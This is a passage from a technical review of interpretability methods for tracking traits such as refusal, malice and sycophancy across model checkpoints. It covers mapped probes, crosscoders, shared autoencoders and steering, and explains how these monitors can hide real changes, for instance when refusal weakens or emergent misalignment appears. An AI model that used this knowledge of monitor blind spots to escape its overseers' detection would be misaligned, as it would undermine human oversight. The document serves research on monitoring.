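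Chen and colleagues also moved probes, steering vectors and whole sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder reads activations and its decoder writes them, so they used both rules, moving the encoder through D and the decoder through U. The moved autoencoders described the larger models poorly without more training, but starting training from them reduced the computation needed to reach a given accuracy by 30–50%. Probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on the mapped activations of a 160-million-parameter one as probes trained on the larger model.

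Steering results were less consistent. After the move, vectors that make a model answer in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for common languages. Among the autoencoder's latents in GPT-2, those that respond to sentence structure moved fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to move either very well or very badly. Directions for malice or honesty concern meaning, so a map's average quality may be a poor indicator of whether it preserved one of them.

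All of these pairs were separate models of different sizes with the same tokeniser. The researchers trained the maps on general web text and suggest trying chat-formatted text next, which would matter for comparing a base model with its chat version.

### Coordinates relative to shared anchors

Fitting a map is unnecessary if researchers describe each activation by its relation to other activations in the same model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose a few hundred example texts as anchors and replaced each activation h(x) with the list of its angles to the anchors' activations:

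r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))].

The list has one number per anchor whatever the model's width, so a probe trained on one model's list can run on another's. Rotation and uniform scaling leave every angle unchanged, but uneven stretching changes some of them. For example, A = diag(2, 1) reduces the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 45 to 27 degrees. The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, which avoids having to match layers between models.

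Probes for unsafe answers kept an average of 85% of their above-chance AUROC when transferred between models, after the researchers used other models to choose the best source. Some transfers failed. A transferred probe that predicts whether a mathematical solution will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. So a low score in shared coordinates doesn't mean that the new model has lost the information.

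Bakker and Louizos also tested actual updates, which bear more directly on checkpoints. They trained probes to detect unsafe requests on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA on 256 or 512 examples of refusal. The ranges cover the four kinds of update.

| Probe | AUROC points lost, 3B model | AUROC points lost, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
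| Anchored, one layer | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Anchored, one layer, anchors recomputed | 2.6–7.6 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Anchored, six layers joined, anchors recomputed | 3.2–6.5 | 0.2–1.5 |

The joined probes clearly held up best, but much of the benefit may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. With one layer, anchoring helped on the smaller model and hurt on the larger one, and the comparison did not include an ordinary probe on the six joined layers.

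The most stable version is also only partly relative, because it measures the updated model's activations against anchors stored from the original model. Those angles would change if the update rotated the whole space. Stored anchors worked after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, when the space had probably moved little, but this is weak evidence that they would work after a long run. Recomputing the anchors restores the protection against rotation, but it made the joined probes worse in six of the eight settings.

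### Dictionaries that cover several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the activation x_c of the same token at each checkpoint c contributes to one shared list of features f, from which the crosscoder rebuilds every checkpoint's activation:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c·x_c + e)

x̂_c = D_c·f + b_c.

Each checkpoint c has its own encoder E_c and decoder D_c. Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each feature's direction at checkpoint c is its column in D_c, so researchers can compare directions across checkpoints without matching features from separate dictionaries.

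Researchers compare the lengths of a feature's columns to see at which checkpoint it is strongest. For two checkpoints, the relative norm is the later column's length divided by the sum of both lengths. If the earlier column has length 1 and the later one has length 3, the relative norm is 0.75, which suggests that the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint. If all activations grow during training, every feature can appear to strengthen, so researchers need to put the activations on a common scale before comparing lengths.

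The study also measures a feature's effect on behaviour. The researchers estimated how much removing the feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form at each checkpoint, then divided the absolute effect at one checkpoint by the sum across all of them. A feature for prepositions in Pythia had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so almost all of its effect was at the last checkpoint. Because the measure ignores the sign of the effect, a feature that first encouraged a behaviour and later discouraged it just as strongly would get 0.5 at each of two checkpoints, as if nothing had changed. A version of the measure for sycophancy or malice should therefore keep the sign.

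These crosscoders worked on successive checkpoints from pretraining runs of 1-billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models. Replacing activations with their reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart in training. However, the features concerned grammar, and the study tested no value-relevant trait. Each crosscoder took roughly 6 hours on one large GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three.

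A shared list of features also makes traits harder to measure. Each feature has one activation per token for all checkpoints together, so it can't directly show that the later model responds more strongly to one prompt. The crosscoder can only represent that difference by changing the feature's column, which affects every prompt, or by using a separate feature. It also can't be trained until all the checkpoints are available.

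Xu and colleagues' SAE-Track can be used during a training run, because each checkpoint's autoencoder starts from the previous one. Chen and colleagues' results support this approach, since latents that started from a moved autoencoder turned less during training than those that started from random values. But small turns add up. If a latent's direction has a cosine of 0.98 with its previous direction at each handover, and the turns are unrelated to each other, its expected cosine with the original after 20 handovers is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. A latent's meaning can therefore change while its index stays the same, so researchers should regularly rerun the passages originally used to label each latent.

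### How a map can hide a real change

None of these studies followed a value-relevant trait through a series of checkpoints. When researchers map one checkpoint's activations onto another's, the map can remove the change they want to measure, and a better fit won't prevent this. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction before fine-tuning and 5 afterward, while harmless prompts average 0 both times. If researchers fit a linear map from the new activations to the old ones on these same prompts, the map will double that coordinate. The mapped averages are again 10 and 0, so refusal seems intact.

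If the activation for refusal halves between two checkpoints, the model may now represent refusal half as strongly, or it may represent refusal on a smaller scale, with doubled weights in later layers making up the difference. The activations at that layer are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence about how the rest of the network uses the activation, such as steering results or the model's answers.

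Limiting the map to a rotation removes part of the problem, because a rotation can't stretch anything and the gap would remain 5. But if the change really was a harmless change of scale, the comparison would falsely show a loss of refusal. A more flexible map tends to remove such differences, which are only a matter of coordinates, but it also tends to hide real changes.

A map's flexibility also depends on the number of texts used to fit it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear map with an offset and no penalty can generally reproduce the old activations of up to 4,097 texts perfectly, whatever training did to the model. A perfect fit on the 115 prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used for their monitor would therefore be no evidence of how much training changed the model.

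Anchors have the same problem. Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the training examples for each task, which in the safety tasks include harmful requests. If fine-tuning moves the representations of all harmful requests together, recomputed anchors move with them, and the angles no longer reflect some of the change. This helps keep a probe working, but it is a flaw when the goal is to measure how far those representations moved.

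### What neutral text can and can't reveal

The usual remedy is to fit the map on text unrelated to the trait. In the refusal example, encyclopaedia articles might show no change of scale along the refusal direction. The map would then leave that coordinate unchanged, and the fall from 10 to 5 would stay visible.

This works only if neutral text varies enough along the trait direction to estimate how that direction changed between checkpoints. Ridge regression shrinks the map most along directions where the inputs vary little. In one dimension with a true slope of 1, the fitted slope is S/(S + α), where S is the summed squared variation of the inputs and α is the penalty. With α = 10, a direction with S = 100 gets a slope of 0.91, but one with S = 5 gets only 0.33. If neutral articles vary that little along the direction for malice, the map will shrink malice to a third of its true value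 and make the new checkpoint look less malicious than it is.

Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target model's activations on held-out neutral text, but only 23–47% on the sentiment texts and 13–26% on the truthfulness texts. The moved probes still kept most of their accuracy, so a poor overall fit doesn't prove that the map lost the concept. The fit between two checkpoints should be far better, but a good fit on neutral text doesn't show how well the map handles the trait.

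The remedy also assumes that the change of interest does not appear on neutral text. Emergent misalignment does appear there, and the seven-trait monitor relies on the average shift in activations that comes with it on mostly neutral prompts. Least squares with an offset makes the average mapped activation equal the old average on the texts used for fitting. The monitor's reading on those texts would then be zero at every checkpoint, however misaligned the model became.

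Researchers can keep the map between checkpoints from erasing the average shift in activations by measuring that shift separately. They subtract each checkpoint's average activation, fit the map to what remains, and report how far the average moved along the trait direction. Interpreting that movement still requires a benign fine-tune for comparison.

Held-out texts provide a further check. With d₀ as the old direction, researchers can compute

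r(x) = d₀·(M·h_k(x) + b) − d₀·h₀(x),

which is the change in a text's score that remains after mapping. On neutral texts that played no part in the fitting, the spread of r(x) shows the map's ordinary error. If harmful prompts average −4 and the error on neutral texts is about 0.5, the map does not explain the fall. If the error is about 5, a shift of −4 on a single prompt means little.

The choice of held-out texts matters as much as the calculation. More encyclopaedia articles would test the map only on the kind of text it was fitted to. Harmless requests with the same format and vocabulary as the harmful ones are a better test, because they show whether the map fails on all such text or only when the trait is present. Harmless texts can't test the map along directions in which they don't vary, so some doubt remains unless researchers also check the model's behaviour.

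### An order of checks for a new checkpoint

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole. It puts the checks that need the least work and the fewest assumptions first.

1. Run one stored set of texts through both checkpoints. It should include neutral passages, examples of the trait, and harmless lookalikes in the same chat format. If the activations have moved very little compared with the gap between the groups, use the frozen direction and stop.
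2. Apply the frozen direction to examples whose labels don't depend on the model. If it still ranks them well but the scores have shifted, recompute the scale and threshold, and report the shift itself, since it may be a real change in the trait.
3. If the ranking has become worse, fit a rotation on neutral passages after subtracting each checkpoint's average. Use a general linear map only if it clearly lowers the error on held-out passages and lookalikes.
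4. Move the direction by the probe rule to read scores and by the steering rule to steer. Report the mapped scores next to the map's error on held-out text, with the movement of the average given separately.
5. Repeat the measurements on a benign fine-tune of similar length, and on a checkpoint whose behaviour is known to have changed. If the known change disappears after mapping, the map is too flexible to use.
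6. If the frozen, mapped and refitted readings still disagree, label a sample of the new checkpoint's own answers, and treat the internal score as unreliable until it matches them.

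## When a direction stays readable but its effect on behaviour changes

Even a perfect map between two checkpoints shows only where a direction has gone, not how the rest of the network uses it. When researchers call a direction "the same" at two checkpoints, they may mean that the vector points the same way, that it still separates the same inputs, or that it still produces the same behaviour. Cosine similarity tests the first and frozen probes test the second, but neither tests the direction's effect on behaviour.

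A direction's effect on behaviour can change while the direction itself stays the same. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 4 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. Later layers double it and subtract 5, and the model refuses when the result is positive. Harmful requests score 3 and harmless ones −5. Fine-tuning then leaves the coordinate unchanged but reduces the weight that later layers give it from 2 to 1. The refitted direction has a cosine of 1 with the old one, and the old probe still separates the requests perfectly. But harmful requests now score −1, so the model answers them. Steering would reveal the change, because adding 4 to the coordinate on a harmless request used to cause a refusal and no longer does.

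### Post-training changes how models use what they represent

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested for this kind of change in six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Each model's answer score was the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock could grade both the probes and the answers because every text has a known right answer, although authorship is not itself a value.

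He measured both the probes and the models' own answers with d′, the separation between the two groups of texts, where 0 is chance and a negative value means the wrong order. Probes on the last prompt token had a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance or below it, and post-training lowered their d′ by a further 0.34 on average. This drop depended on the prompt's wording, since d′ fell under all three prompts he tried in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and text type. Many models also gave the same answer to almost every text, so post-training mostly changed the ranking behind the answers rather than the words a user would see.

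Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The table gives d′ for refitted probes and for the answers. The maximum is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
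| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Someone who tracked only the probe in Apertus would have seen no change, while the answers went from worse than chance to perfect. (The Gemma base models rarely chose either answer word, so their figures are less reliable.)

The probe's training examples also mattered. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe fitted on simple statements without "not" ranked negated statements in the wrong order, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. After SFT, a probe fitted in the same way ranked them correctly, with values of 0.69 and 3.05. Training can therefore change what a "truth direction" measures on inputs that were not used to fit it.

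### Which tokens carry the change

In the authorship task, Laubrock also moved probes between base and final models. At the text tokens, the probes' average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last prompt token, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the top third of the layers. The stability at the text tokens is partly a ceiling effect, but on the chat messages, where the probes were not near ceiling, the largest loss was still only 0.16. Many trait monitors read the last prompt token, where post-training changed these models most, though mainly in the upper layers.

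He used activation patching to find out which tokens' activations accounted for the change in the answers. He ran the base and SFT versions on the same prompt, replaced one model's activations at chosen tokens in one layer with the other's, and then ran the remaining layers. These are the d′ values of Apertus's answers on textbook summaries after swaps at layer 16 of 32.

| Activations replaced | SFT model given base activations | Base model given SFT activations |
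|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| Tokens of the text | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Tokens after the text | 0.41 | −0.42 |

Swapping the activations on the text itself had almost no effect. Swapping those on the tokens after it, which include the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference between the checkpoints. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern, though in Apertus's lower layers the text tokens also carried part of the difference. The −0.42 score is well below what either Apertus model scores alone, so mixing two checkpoints can itself affect the result.

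The improvement on negated statements arose differently in the two models. In OLMo 2, replacing only the base model's activations for the statement with the SFT model's at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encoded the statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, the same swap transferred at most 23% at any layer, while swapping in the activations for the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The last-token probe was perfect in both models throughout, so its accuracy could not have shown whether SFT had changed the encoding or how the model used it.

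### A small training signal can redirect the answers

Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false judgements in the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but no requests to judge authorship. This might explain why one task improved and the other got worse. To test whether training examples can have this effect, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles. The last column shows how much a probe's d′ fell when it was moved between the base and fine-tuned models, measured at the last prompt token in the upper layers.

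| Added judgements | Answers, newspaper | Answers, textbook | Answers, chat | Probe loss, newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 | 2.09 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 | 0.86 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts but made them worse than chance on chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship differ from those in news. Refitted probes detected authorship in the chat messages about as well as before.

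Random labels made the old probe less accurate but hardly changed how the answers ranked the newspaper texts. The models' overall preference for "AI" or "human" varied widely between random seeds, though, so their behaviour did change in this respect. The experiment shows that a few training examples can change how a model uses what it represents. It doesn't explain the decline after the official SFT, because training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

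### When the content of a trait changes

The behaviour behind a direction can also change while its name stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model label the answers they used to build their persona vectors in OLMo-3. They divided evil into four types: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. For sycophancy, they looked for emotional validation, acceptance of a false premise, and failure to address a problematic view (indirectness).

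Most of these proportions stayed fairly stable through pretraining, but sadism became more common among the evil answers early on, and indirectness became steadily less common among the sycophantic ones. In Apertus-8B, sadism also became more common, but indirectness did not decline.

A less interesting explanation for the growth in sadism is that the model got better at following the prompts, which describe Alex as someone who enjoys causing suffering. The labels also describe the answers used to extract each vector, not what the vector does when added to a model.

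The steering results address this directly, but only at the end of pretraining. In OLMo-3, an evil vector built from descriptions and one built from dialogues raised the evil score by similar amounts, but the dialogue vector produced more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism instead. Because two vectors can have similar scores but quite different effects, anyone who steers with a trait vector at successive checkpoints should read some of the answers as well as score them.

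### Preference optimisation weakens the effect

In OLMo-3's post-training, steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective during DPO, not SFT. Reinforcement learning then reduced the effect only slightly more. Since vectors from pretraining still work in the finished chat model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training weakens a persona without erasing its direction.

The evidence fits a direction that survives while its effect on behaviour shrinks. However, the measured drop was in the model's response to steering, which is different from how often it gives evil answers unprompted. The experiments also used new steering strengths for the post-trained models, so the change between the base model and SFT is hard to interpret. Impoliteness, by contrast, fell at SFT, perhaps because the example answers were polite.

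This result replicated only partly. Steering remained more effective in the Apertus chat model than in the OLMo-3 chat model, although Apertus had also gone through preference training. The exception was evil vectors taken from most of pretraining. The researchers tested only one post-trained version of Apertus, so they could not tell which stage caused any weakening.

### Old features in new contexts

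When researchers apply one SAE to two models, each feature keeps the same direction by construction, but it can respond to different inputs in each model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in six pairs of base and chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using SAEs trained on the base models. They focused on the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10–50% were active in both. The SAEs still captured part of what had changed, since their reconstruction error was 30–70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations.

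*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also applies existing SAEs to a fine-tuned model and argues that any change in their output must reflect a real change in the representation. The activations must have changed, but even a small shift can push a weak feature below its cut-off, so low overlap between the features active before and after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model behaves differently.

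Galichin and colleagues tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked each model's features by how much more they activated on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The models shared only 5 of their top 64 features. Galichin and colleagues then approximated the chat model's refusal direction with each set of 64 and used each approximation to steer the chat model.

| Test on the chat model | With the chat model's top features | With the base model's top features |
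|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | About 50% | Under 5% |

This is good causal evidence that features already in the base model's dictionary help control refusal in the chat model, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning created nothing new. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only 26% of the direction's squared length, and a dictionary trained on the base model may have no features for whatever is new. The researchers also read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model after a plain line break, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the format.

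This pattern may extend beyond refusal. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning for reasoning also reused features shared with the base model, while suppressing some features specific to the base model.

### What a projection leaves open

An unchanged projection doesn't show that a model's values are unchanged, because later layers may use the same signal differently. For example, models can begin to answer harmful requests even though their activations still distinguish these from harmless ones. A projection may also change without any change in behaviour, either because the model encodes the same information in a new way or because the change is too small to affect its answers. Testing the model's answers can reveal a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the direction contributed to it.

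Repeating an intervention at each checkpoint helps show whether a direction's effect on behaviour has changed. Steering tests whether the direction can still influence the model, while ablation removes the direction to test whether the model depends on it. Laubrock shifted activations along the direction that separates true from false negated statements. After SFT, this moved the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus in the right direction by more than control directions did. In the base models, he could not distinguish the effect from that of the controls. He treats this only as a consistency check, because the direction at the last token may just reflect the answer the model is about to give.

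Testing a trait in open-ended answers takes far more work than reading a projection. Moskvoretskii and colleagues drew ten continuations for each of 20 questions, and a judge scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence. With eight conditions (an unsteered baseline, the real vector, and three runs each of random and shuffled controls), one trait at one checkpoint requires 1,600 continuations and 3,200 scores. Four traits at 17 checkpoints would require 108,800 continuations.

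Steering strength is also hard to choose. In Apertus, a strength that worked at late checkpoints made early ones incoherent, so the researchers used 0.2 for the early checkpoints and 0.5 for the later ones. This makes comparisons between the two groups unreliable. A fairer method would set the strength at each checkpoint so that steering disturbs neutral text by the same amount, as Sadeghi and Becker did between models, but this requires extra calibration.

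Laubrock's method takes less computation. He measured the change in the log-probabilities of two fixed answers and reused the stored computation for the rest of the prompt, which made it practical to test 100 control directions. However, such scores can be misleading for traits. Nadaf found that harmless training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers almost as much as harmful training did.

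A sensible compromise is to steer and ablate the direction at the first and last checkpoints, and at any checkpoint where the projection and the behaviour diverge, measuring the effect on generated answers. Even then, a null result at one layer doesn't show that the model has stopped using the direction, and a positive result may come from a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use.
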